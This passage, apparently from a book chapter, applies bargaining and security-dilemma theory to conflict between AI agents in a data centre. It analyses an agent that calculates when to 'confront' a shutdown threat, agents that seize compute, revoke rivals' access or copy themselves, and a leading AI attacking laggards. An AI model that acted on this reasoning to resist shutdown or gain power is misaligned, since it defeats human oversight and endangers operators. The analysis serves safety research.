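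Fearon suggests that a state may also fight a destructive war, even one it expects to lose, to convince others that it would be hard to subjugate. If agents C and D were watching, B might fight A over a few units to discourage C and D from making their own demands.

Rivals can also disagree about the odds. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance. If fighting would use up 10 units of each agent's resources, A wants at least 70 of the 100 units at stake and B wants at least 50, so they see no deal that both would accept. The same happens whenever their estimates add up to more than 120 per cent. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from private information or from limits on their reasoning. He suspects that these limits may matter more than private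 information about strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn adversary concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Agents built on language models may be prone to the same failure, since two of them can draw different conclusions from the same log.

Private information explains short fights better than long ones. Powell notes that after a few years of civil war both sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength and determination, yet many of these wars continue. He also argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted, which is the opposite of what a purely informational account would predict. If two software agents were still fighting after hundreds of encounters, the reason would probably not be ignorance of each other.

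### Power that shifts

Agents who know everything about each other can still fail to make a deal. Suppose A and B divide the 100 units afresh in each of ten periods, and a fight now would settle all ten. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight in the first period, but an upgrade will raise this to 0.9 from the second period onwards.

If B fights now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning 1,000 units and uses up 10 units in the attempt, so it can expect 390. If it waits until the second period, its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent and only 900 units remain, so it could expect only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 units from a fight. A could then prevent a fight by giving B 80 units over the nine remaining periods. Even if A also gave up all 100 units in the first period, B would end up with at most 180, so B fights now.

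Both would have preferred a deal. A can expect 590 units from the fight. If it could bind itself to give B 40 units in every period, A would get 600 and B would get 400. A would willingly make that promise in the first period, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep it in the second. This is a *commitment problem*, in which the parties can't make or keep a deal because one of them can't bind its future conduct.

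B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a later attack by A. A's motives never change, and B doesn't misjudge them. Fearon thinks German leaders had this kind of fear in 1914, as they watched the Russian army grow. A promise by Russia not to press its advantage in the Balkans once it was stronger would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that this caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk a world war.

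Powell derives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Leaving aside the discounting of future rewards, bargaining fails when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by never fighting. A could secure 590 units by fighting in the first period and 800 by fighting in the second, a rise of 210, while peace saves only 20, so nothing A could credibly promise would be enough to prevent a fight.

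Slower growth would make peace possible. If A's chance rose in equal steps from 0.6 in the first period to 0.9 in the tenth, A could give B 70 units at first and somewhat less in each later period, and B would never do better by fighting. Peace would also be possible after a single jump, if it were small. If A's chance rose to two-thirds and stayed there, A could give B just enough compensation by handing over all 100 units in the first period.

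A rising agent may also have reason to give away some of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains. Fearon interprets this as a way to give the rivals less reason to attack. A could likewise share its upgrade with B, provided the upgrade still worked after the transfer and A could not take it back.

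Sometimes the prize is itself a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because its leaders believed that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Computing capacity is likely to be such a prize for AI agents. If B gives A the account that schedules jobs for the whole machine, A will be in a stronger position in every later negotiation. B will therefore find even a small concession hard to make, although it could easily do without the account. Powell shows that the same mechanism explains these disputes, wars over an expected shift in power, and attacks by states that gain from striking first.

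He also describes how war can result from the burden of staying armed, which the models above leave out. Suppose A and B each have to use 10 units per period to guard against the other for as long as both remain. Ten periods of armed peace would use up 200 units, while one fight would use up 20. The agents could then expect 980 units between them from fighting immediately but only 800 from peace, and no division of 800 can give both what they expect from the fight. A binding promise not to attack would avoid this problem by removing the need for guards.

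### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes can't be divided. Only one agent can have the sole administrator account, just as only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that such a prize could in principle cause a war, but doubts that it often does, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

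AI Safety Book's *Conflict* still lists indivisible prizes as a separate reason why AI agents might fight, but Powell argues that they are another commitment problem. If two agents each want sole control of an account, and agent A would win a fight for it 60 per cent of the time, both would prefer a lottery with the same odds because it avoids the damage of fighting. But the loser of the lottery may then prefer to fight, so the lottery may not prevent a fight unless both agents can bind themselves to accept the result. Software agents probably face fewer indivisible prizes than states do, since they can take turns using a processor or an account by the minute.

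### Four causes of costly conflict

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and introduces a series of posts on when such systems would fight. In that series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines *costly conflict* as any outcome that every agent involved likes less than some other available outcome. This includes both a ruinous attack and two agents wasting a few units on duplicate backups. Clifton attributes costly conflict to private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, or preferences that give agents little reason to avoid conflict.

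Private information causes conflict only if agents cannot disclose it or have a reason not to. Clifton describes circumstances in which all agents would reveal their strength if they could prove it. The strongest would prove theirs so that rivals gave way. The next strongest could then no longer be mistaken for the strongest, so they would gain nothing by hiding their strength and would prove it too, as would each weaker agent in turn. This process, called *unravelling*, can stop if the proof also exposes a weakness, such as B's flaw in the scheduler, which A could repair.

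Fearon assumes that the parties find a peaceful equilibrium if one exists, so his account leaves out miscoordination. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the game of chicken described earlier, an agent does better to insist on the priority slot if it thinks the other will insist less than 40 per cent of the time. If A and B each think the other has a 30 per cent chance of insisting, both insist and the machine crashes, even though neither has hidden its strength or broken a promise. Agents that can make binding commitments face a similar problem, because they may commit to incompatible demands.

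The fourth cause is what agents want. A spiteful agent, such as the hostile A described earlier, counts its rival's losses in a fight as a benefit. Suppose A subtracts B's units from its own when it ranks outcomes. In the first example, it would then reject any split that gave it less than 60 units, and the bargaining range would shrink from 50–70 to 60–70. If B felt the same way about A, only the 60–40 split would remain, and neither would prefer it to fighting. A liking for risk can have a similar effect, as can an unwillingness to stop punishing a rival that has refused one's terms.

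Agents without malice have no spite by definition, but Clifton points out that training could produce spite unintentionally. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its standing by lowering an opponent's score.

### Is the list complete?

Clifton claims that these causes account for every costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. The argument uses a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about agents with no private information. If such agents can make commitments conditional on one another's and can draw lots together, they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself. So if every equilibrium of their game is wasteful, they must lack at least one of these abilities. Private information may also rule out an efficient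 equilibrium.

In all remaining cases a good equilibrium exists, but the agents don't play it. They may have settled into a worse one. Or they may not be in equilibrium, either because they failed to coordinate or because at least one of them chose a strategy that could never lead to an efficient outcome, perhaps out of fear that others will punish cooperation.

This reasoning is persuasive, since a good equilibrium either exists or doesn't. It is less reassuring as a list of things to watch for, because Clifton leaves two cases out of the main list as unlikely. In one, agents coordinate on an equilibrium that both dislike although a better one is available. Software agents could easily end up in this situation. In the stag hunt described earlier, A and B both lock their files because each expects the other to. If developers copy that habit into every new version, nothing in the agents' experience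 will correct it.

The claim also covers only agents that maximise expected utility. The three Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment hardly failed to reach a deal, since nobody had told them there was anyone to negotiate with. An agent that misreads a log or miscalculates its chances may start a fight that an ideal agent would not have started. Clifton's list therefore covers only the problems that would remain if AI agents reasoned perfectly.

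Powell warned that "commitment problem" is only a label if the inability to commit leads to conflict in a different way each time. The warning applies to Clifton's list, where "inability to commit" covers prisoner's dilemmas, upgrades and disputed lotteries. To prevent a particular fight, someone would still need to know which of these was involved.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Very capable agents might solve these problems by letting rivals inspect copies of themselves, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fail, at least for a time.

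Agents in a race may not have time to do what cooperation requires. An agent that can't yet prove its intentions might be able to redesign itself, or build a successor, so that others could check them. But if the redesign takes months, rivals that skip it may pull ahead, so the agent might have to choose between becoming trustworthy and keeping up.

Agents may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they gain abilities that would help them make peace, such as examining a rival's inner workings or foreseeing where their own reasoning will lead. In that case they would handle private information and commitments not much better than humans do.

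The third reason is limited computation. A very complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could determine it only by simulating the system in many situations, which would take a lot of computing power. The rival would also have to check that the information it received was genuine and complete.

The first two reasons would matter most during a period of fast progress with several competing systems, and would matter little once the tools for cooperation were easy to use and common. The third could last indefinitely, but Clifton illustrates it with complex civilisations in the far future. It seems less pressing for agents like A and B, since a theorem prover's willingness to fight for processors might depend on only a few facts about its task and deadline. All three are reasons why conflict could happen, and Clifton attaches no probabilities to them.

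### Features of AI that make deals harder

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that three obstacles to a deal would be unusually large in a conflict between AI systems and humans: disagreement about who would win, rapid shifts in power, and a shortage of obvious places to stop fighting. These obstacles look different when both rivals are AIs.

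Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a fight. Developers and users have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and these systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. There are also no earlier wars with AIs to learn from. These difficulties carry over to rivalry between AIs, since one AI may find another's network as hard to interpret as a human would.

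Goldstein notes that an uncertain outcome does not by itself cause a disagreement, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way. He expects humans and AIs to disagree because they analyse evidence differently, and because many humans will assume that AIs can never be more than docile tools. Two AI agents would be less prone to such disagreements, since they run on the same sort of hardware and make decisions at similar speeds. If they are copies of one model, each can also learn a good deal about the other by studying itself. But neither would know what instructions the other has received, which tools it controls or who would come to its aid, so either could still bluff.

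Goldstein gives three reasons to expect fast shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing capacity, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may begin to improve themselves. But the bargaining model depends on relative power. If A and B improve at the same pace, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 however capable both become, and neither has a reason to attack before the other grows stronger. The danger is greatest when upgrades arrive at different times. Two agents from competing developers might take turns in the lead, and whichever was ahead would know its advantage was about to end.

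Goldstein also expects disputes over self-improvement to be especially hard to settle, because any compromise that permits some improvement also permits some shift in power. The worked example suggests that this is too pessimistic, since A and B could stay at peace despite a small jump in A's strength, or a larger gain spread over several periods, as long as A compensated B early enough. An agreement to improve slowly might work, although each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

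The third obstacle concerns how far a fight goes once it has begun. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Limiting the war is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. To form that expectation without talking, enemies need what the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to both. Schelling's examples include shorelines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits tend to work when they apply to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no equivalent of human civilians, cities or territory.

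This problem is much smaller between two AIs. A and B both have backups, running jobs and users' data, so both could follow a rule such as "leave the backups alone", and each could retaliate if the other broke it. Agents trained on similar text may also find the same boundaries obvious. Two very different systems, such as a trading program and a fleet of robots, would have less in common.

Similarity doesn't help when the agents need to do different things. In the game of chicken, two agents that reason identically will both insist or both give way. To get the better result, where one insists and the other gives way, they need something that distinguishes them, such as which one arrived first or the outcome of a coin toss that both accept.

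### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger ones to people who step on ant-hills. He argues that as the gap in power widens, the stronger side loses less by fighting, and models of strategic conflict stop being useful.

For example, suppose A would win 99 per cent of the time and use up only 0.1 units in fighting. It can expect 98.9 units from a fight, so it would accept a settlement only if B kept no more than 1.1. If B would still use up 10 units in fighting, it does better to surrender everything than to resist. Both sides would still prefer some settlements to a fight, but A can gain at most 1.1 units by settling. If negotiating would use up more than that, A does better to attack without making an offer.

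## When fear of attack leads to attack

A much stronger agent may attack because it has little to lose. Two evenly matched agents can end up fighting because each fears that the other will strike first, even though each would rather leave the other alone. Suppose A and B must each choose simultaneously whether to hold back or to strike by locking the other out of the data centre. A's payoff is listed first.

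| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A strikes | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is a stag hunt, so neither agent gains by striking a rival that will hold back. But A doesn't know for certain what B will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 50q from holding back and 40q + 20(1 − q) from striking. Holding back is better only if q is above two-thirds. If A puts q at 60 per cent, it can expect 30 from holding back and 32 from striking, so it strikes even though it thinks B is probably peaceful.

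Now suppose a faster method of attack raises the payoff for surprising a restrained rival from 40 to 48. Both agents still prefer peace to any other outcome, but A now holds back only if it is at least about 91 per cent sure that B will too.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the stag hunt to explain why states content with what they have may still arm against each other. In a *security dilemma*, many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whereas a homeowner can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

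A British army memorandum of 1903 is an example of this reasoning. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer reasoned that if both built one, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that the writer never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

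Jervis thinks the fear of being caught defenceless does the most to drive the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because the sea protected it, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Suppose each agent in the data centre keeps a backup that leaves it with 15 units after a surprise attack instead of none. With the original payoff of 40 for a surprise attack, A now needs to be only one-third sure that B won't attack, down from two-thirds.

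### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a fight neither wanted. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Each layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to shoot.

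To test this idea, Schelling gives each player a known chance of attacking even when it would do better to hold back, whether through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. He finds that mutual suspicion either adds nothing to the original danger or makes a fight certain, with no gradual build-up of fear in between. Suppose B has a 20 per cent chance of striking because of a software fault. That is below the one-third that A can tolerate in the first table, so A holds back. If A's own fault rate is also below one-third, B can work out that A will hold back, and neither has anything to fear beyond the faults themselves. If B's fault rate is 40 per cent, A does better to strike. B knows this and strikes too, even if A has no faults.

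This result depends on both players knowing both probabilities and trusting each other to choose the outcome that is best for both. Schelling gets a gradual spiral only by changing the model. In one version the players are nervous, and each becomes somewhat more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened, which is more a reflex than a decision. Language-model agents might behave similarly if alarming messages shift the probabilities of their next actions. Experiments with simulated crises can test this.

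Fear of attack can also lead to attack through false alarms, even when both agents are entirely calm. Suppose A and B each have a monitor that scans the logs for signs of an attack and strikes back automatically. If a monitor is set to require strong evidence, it misses half of all real attacks but raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of quiet days. Setting it to act on weak evidence reduces missed attacks to 10 per cent but increases false alarms to 10 per cent of quiet days. If A becomes more worried about B, it has a reason to choose the more sensitive setting. This makes A more dangerous to B, which then has a reason to do the same. Once both have switched, the chance that at least one monitor strikes on a quiet day rises from about 2 per cent to 19 per cent, assuming their errors are independent, although neither agent has become any more hostile.

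Schelling notes that such a spiral may level off or keep escalating, depending on how sharply each side reacts. Even if it levels off, both sides would be better off with less sensitive alarms. They would have trouble enforcing an agreement on this, because how sensitive the alarms are depends on how much evidence each side will require in a future emergency, and the other side can't easily observe that.

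Schelling suggests making changes that both sides can see. An agent could deliberately weaken its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same logic, A might gain by giving B a better log scanner. But Schelling warns that some improvements in warning don't help, because they lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

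### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can distinguish preparations for attack from those for defence.

Attack can have an advantage over defence in two ways. If it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack, the two sides are likely to race to arm. If striking with the weapons they already have is better than waiting, a crisis can turn into a war very quickly. In both cases, it is too dangerous for states to wait for clear evidence of what a rival is doing.

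When defence has the advantage, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, so the arms race slows to a stop. When defensive preparations also look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning by acquiring the means to attack. Jervis combines these two variables, whether defence has the advantage and whether it can be told apart from offence, into four possible worlds.

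| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look the same | Doubly dangerous: states arm and strike to protect themselves | A milder dilemma: states can often be secure together |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the truth. Before 1914 most European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, so they wanted to move first once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favour the defence overwhelmingly. If the leaders had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and each side could have done so without making the other more inclined to strike.

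Nuclear weapons can produce a similar result in a different way. Neither side can stop an attack, but if each can protect enough missiles to destroy the attacker afterwards, neither gains by striking first. If the missiles are vulnerable on the ground, each side has a reason to strike first, because it may lose them by waiting.

### What software agents could use against each other

*Network intrusion* is hard to classify as attack or defence. If A finds a flaw in the scheduling software, it can repair the flaw or use it to break into B's account, and the search looks the same in both cases. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, reports that cybersecurity research tends to find that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though the draft also cites a more sceptical study. With heavy investment, defenders may have the advantage.

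Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them at random. If each finds one, the chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is only 5 per cent. If each finds ten, the defender has almost certainly missed at least one of the attacker's ten. The defender's position improves only when it has found nearly all the flaws, and it is safe once it has repaired all 20. It is uncertain whether AI agents will search thoroughly enough to reach that point, especially as new code brings new flaws.

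*Revoking access* can give a large advantage to whoever acts first. In commonly used permission systems, if A and B both hold administrator accounts, either can remove the other's permissions with one command, and the other can't then do the same. An operator can remove the incentive to act first by requiring a second approval, or by restoring any account that an agent removes. Denying B access to A's own files is plainly defensive, but an account that lets A do this may also let it lock B out of everything.

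Copying an agent to another machine makes it harder to destroy, much as the backups in the earlier example did. Software can be copied, but that doesn't show that any particular agent could copy itself without help. Many agents send their requests to a model on a company's servers, so a copy of the agent's files would not include the model. Copies also don't necessarily reassure rivals. Jervis observes that when a state has little to lose from a breakdown of cooperation, others have less assurance that it will behave well. An agent with copies out of B's reach might therefore frighten B more than one protected only by a locked file.

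Seizing computing capacity could make later attacks easier. Armies usually find conquest harder as they advance, because their supply lines grow longer and the local people resist. A processor works the same for a new user, so A could immediately use the units it takes from B to take more. This is conjecture, since the captured units might be locked, encrypted or useless for the purpose. B could infer little about A's intentions from A's extra capacity, because the same processors could run a proof search or an attack.

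Intrusion and revocation could therefore put A and B in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, at least if both have broad permissions on poorly maintained software. Separate accounts, protected backups and visible limits on what each agent can reach would move them towards his doubly stable world. A data centre's operator can choose many of these conditions, whereas states mostly have to accept their geography.

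### Rivals without a common authority

Structural realists in political science explain rivalry between states by their situation, whatever their character. No higher authority protects states, so each must protect itself, and democracies and dictatorships alike seek power. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that states want enough power to be secure, and that a state that seeks too much provokes others to ally against it. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argued that great powers try to get as much power as they can because they can't know what others intend or how much power will be enough.

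Nothing in the reasoning is specific to humans, and it fits agents with unrelated final goals. But it assumes that the agents have no protector, can harm each other and need to survive. AI agents may not meet these conditions.

A and B have an operator who can enforce rules, restore deleted files and isolate an agent that misbehaves. They may also fall under human law through their owners, who can sue each other or call the police. As long as this protection works, A and B are more like householders than states. It works less well if the agents belong to rival companies or governments, or if they act faster than anyone can respond. The agents may then face the same dangers as they would without an authority, even though one formally exists.

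The comparison with states is also weaker because an agent, unlike a conquered state, can often be restored from a file. If A's final goal is to prove theorems, it may not matter to A which copy proves them, and if one copy were destroyed, A would then lose little more than the interrupted work. But an agent with no backup is much easier to destroy than a state. Jervis remarks that international life is less brutal than Hobbes's state of nature partly because states are harder to kill than people. Software agents could be very hard or very easy to destroy, depending on who controls their copies.

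### An agent that expects to be shut down

An operator who can protect A can also shut it down, and so can a rival that gains the operator's powers. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an agent that can be shut down would gain by removing that threat. He has humans in mind as the threat, but his calculation is the same if B is the one who can shut A down.

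The agent earns 1 unit of reward in each period that it runs. If it cooperates, it faces a probability p of permanent shutdown in each period. If it confronts the threat, it earns nothing in that period and pays a one-off cost C, then runs forever in safety. With γ as the discount factor introduced earlier, the two choices are worth

cooperate: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

confront: γ/(1 − γ) − C

A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period can expect about 50.25 units from cooperating and 99 − C from confronting, where C is the cost of confrontation. It gains by confronting if C is below 48.75 units. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, C must be below about 3.7 units. An agent with γ = 0.5 never gains, even if C is zero, because it cares too little about the periods it would save. Saklakov also shows that an agent won't confront if its own objective includes a large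 enough penalty for doing so.

These figures assume that confrontation always succeeds, which is optimistic for rivals of similar strength. If failure instead meant immediate shutdown, then with γ = 0.99, a 1 per cent risk and a cost of 1 unit, the agent would need a chance of success above about 52 per cent. In many contests between equals, its chance would be lower.

Saklakov then adds a second player, who can trust the agent or shut it down first. He concludes that peace is stable only if the agent would lose by confronting. But he keeps p fixed even when the other player chooses trust. If trust means that the other player will never shut the agent down, p is zero. With γ = 0.99, cooperation is then worth 100 units and confrontation at most 99, so peace is an equilibrium. As in a security dilemma, the agent's motive for attack came from the threat of shutdown, and credible reassurance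 would remove that motive. The reassurance has to be very good, though. With a remaining risk of 0.1 per cent per period, the agent would still give up about 8 units to be rid of the threat.

Saklakov only conjectures that, among several AI agents, one with something to gain from seizing power could draw all the others into conflict.

### How the number of rivals matters

Theorists of international relations disagree about how many great powers make the international order most stable. Waltz favoured two, because each can concentrate on the other and neither depends much on allies. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that several powers are safer, since each must divide its attention and a rival in one dispute may be a partner in the next. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that one dominant power can keep the peace because no other state is strong enough to challenge it. Arguments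 based on limited attention may not apply to software, which can monitor many rivals at once.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also favour several powers, but for a different reason. They suppose each new superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one such AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans may also find a place in a coalition. This assumes that each AI's chance is largely independent of the others', but developers who use similar methods may produce AIs with the same faults. The argument also concerns human safety rather than peace among the AIs. They concede that lasting conflict between AIs could harm humans as bystanders, and that a single AI might be better for humanity if such conflict were likely enough.

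Most of their draft concerns whether several AIs would survive at all. They imagine a leader that becomes capable of attack before a laggard does. An attack disables its target permanently unless the target has already completed a defence, which then protects it for good. The leader can win if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. A laggard can finish its defence in time only if it is less than 10 days behind. If attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, the leader can win however short the lag is.

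A leader that could win gains by attacking only if it expects to do better than by coexisting with the laggard. Suppose it values victory at 100, coexistence at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It then gains by attacking if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If other agents would punish a failed attack by refusing to trade, making failure worth 0, the chance must be above 60 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect leaders to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

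They also find that doubt about who is ahead favours defence. An agent that may be behind has to expect that another agent will strike while it is still preparing its own attack. In the bargaining model, uncertainty about strength can instead cause a fight. The results differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the agents can't make deals, so better information can't help them find one.

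More rivals make total victory harder, because the leader has to beat all of them. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning against each of five rivals, and the contests are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 33 per cent. The lag between one developer and the next is also likely to be shorter when there are many developers.

But having more rivals also gives each agent more to fear. Suppose that A in the first table has several rivals, any one of which could leave it with nothing. If each is 95 per cent likely to hold back, A is 95 per cent safe with one rival but only about 66 per cent safe with eight, just below the two-thirds it needs. More rivals can therefore make it less likely that one agent takes over but more likely that some agent strikes.

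A third party can also start a fight deliberately. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on a mischievous agent that provokes a war between two others through an act whose source is unclear. In a data centre, C might delete some of A's files from an account that looks like B's, then take whatever capacity A and B lose in the fight.

Third parties can restrain a leader too. Suppose A controls 50 units of capacity, B 30 and C 20, and strength depends only on capacity. A is stronger than either rival but no stronger than both together. If A conquered B without losses, C would face an opponent with 80 units, so C has a reason to help B even if it doesn't care what happens to B. Structural realists call this *balancing*. It can fail if B and C each leave the other to resist A, or if one of them accepts a deal from A to abandon the other.

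A coalition can also fail for lack of time. Jervis argues that when attack has the advantage, wars are short and states have to recruit their allies beforehand, which tends to divide them into two tense camps. If A could disable B in a few seconds, C's help would come too late unless B and C had already connected their defences. A coalition also needs to notice the danger while it still has the strength to respond. B and C may still be able to limit A or threaten it with losses if they can see its capacity grow from 50 units to 60, but if A gains a decisive advantage in secret, they may discover it only when A attacks.

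## Whether AI agents could bind themselves to peace

B and C would have less need to watch A's capacity if A could prove that it would never attack them. A software agent can in principle show a rival the code that will make its decisions, while a government can't offer such proof because its promises depend on what its future leaders decide. Commitment problems might therefore be easier to solve between programs than between states.

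### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different program.

Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 50 units if both hold back and 30 if both grab capacity, while a lone grabber gets 70. Each submits this program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, grab." Both hold back. If B submits anything else, A's program grabs, and B gets at most 30 instead of 50. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, although mutual grabbing was the only one when neither agent could see the other's code. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source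 Game Theory* that two programs that always grab are still an equilibrium.

The test for identical code is fragile. If B's developer renames a variable, the programs no longer match, so both grab and end up with 30 units each. The developers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand and update it together.

Bárász and colleagues proposed a more tolerant program in 2014, called FairBot, which holds back if it can prove that its opponent will hold back against it. Critch and colleagues (2022) studied a version that gives up after checking every proof up to a set length. Two such programs seem bound to grab, because A's has to prove something about B's, which depends on what B's can prove about A's, and so on without end. A result in logic called Löb's theorem provides a way out:

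1. Let H be the statement that both programs hold back.
2. If H has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and hold back, which makes H true. The proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if H is provable, then H is true" can also prove H.
4. A proof of H therefore exists, and both programs find it if they search far enough.

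The code no longer has to match. Such a program holds back only after proving that its opponent will too, so no opponent can take advantage of it and get the 70 units.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability, the program holds back unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and does the same. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of programs simulating each other ends after about 20 steps on average. A rival that always grabs gets 70 units in 5 per cent of encounters and 30 in the rest, or 32 on average. It would do better to hold back and get 50.

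Real agents will usually know less about each other than this. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs with partial information about each other, such as that both come from the same model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

A simple calculation suggests how much transparency A and B would need. Suppose A has probability r of spotting a program that is going to grab, and holds back if it doesn't spot one. B can expect 30r + 70(1 − r) units from grabbing, which is less than 50 only if r is above one-half. If a lone grabber could gain lasting control worth 150 units, A would have to catch more than 83 per cent of such programs.

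### Telling a secret only to a rival that is bound

Reading a rival's strategy doesn't solve the problem of private information. In the earlier example, A didn't know how strong B was and risked a fight by making a low offer. B couldn't prove its strength without revealing a flaw that A could then repair.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose that agents reveal such facts only to rivals whose programs are already committed to an agreed response. Suppose A and B both submit a program that gives B 55 units if it is strong and 15 if it is weak. Each program cooperates only with programs that do the same, and otherwise reveals nothing and fights. Either way, B gets 5 units more than it could expect from a fight. A averages 65 units, compared with 60 from the low offer. A can't use what it learns to repair the flaw and demand more,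 because its program is already committed to the deal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers any achievable outcome that gives each agent, given what it knows at the start, at least as much as it could get if the others punished it for breaking the agreement. Such an outcome can be an equilibrium, even if it is fully efficient, on these conditions:

- The agents can read each other's commitments and can't escape their own.
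- They can prove the relevant facts about themselves and can't fake them.
- A rival can't discover those facts just by reading the commitment.
- They start with the same view of how likely each possible fact is, and can base their actions on a shared random signal.

The theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it. If A submits a program that gives a strong B 55 units and B submits one that requires 65, they may still fight.

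DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that nearly achieve this result without identical code. These programs occasionally cooperate unconditionally, so their simulations of each other eventually stop. If they do so 1 per cent of the time, a rival can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff by cheating. The programs must not be able to tell a simulation from the real encounter, because otherwise one might cooperate in simulations and cheat in reality.

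Sharing code may expose what an agent wants to hide. To avoid this, both agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment. The copies could read each other's code and report only what the commitments allow, and the environment would delete its contents if either tried to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and the ability to commit that this requires.

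### Changing a goal to get a better deal

An agent might also make its promises credible by changing what it wants. This seems to contradict the argument that agents protect their goals, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent may have reason to make an exception if it expects the change to serve its present goal, the agent depends on how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal.

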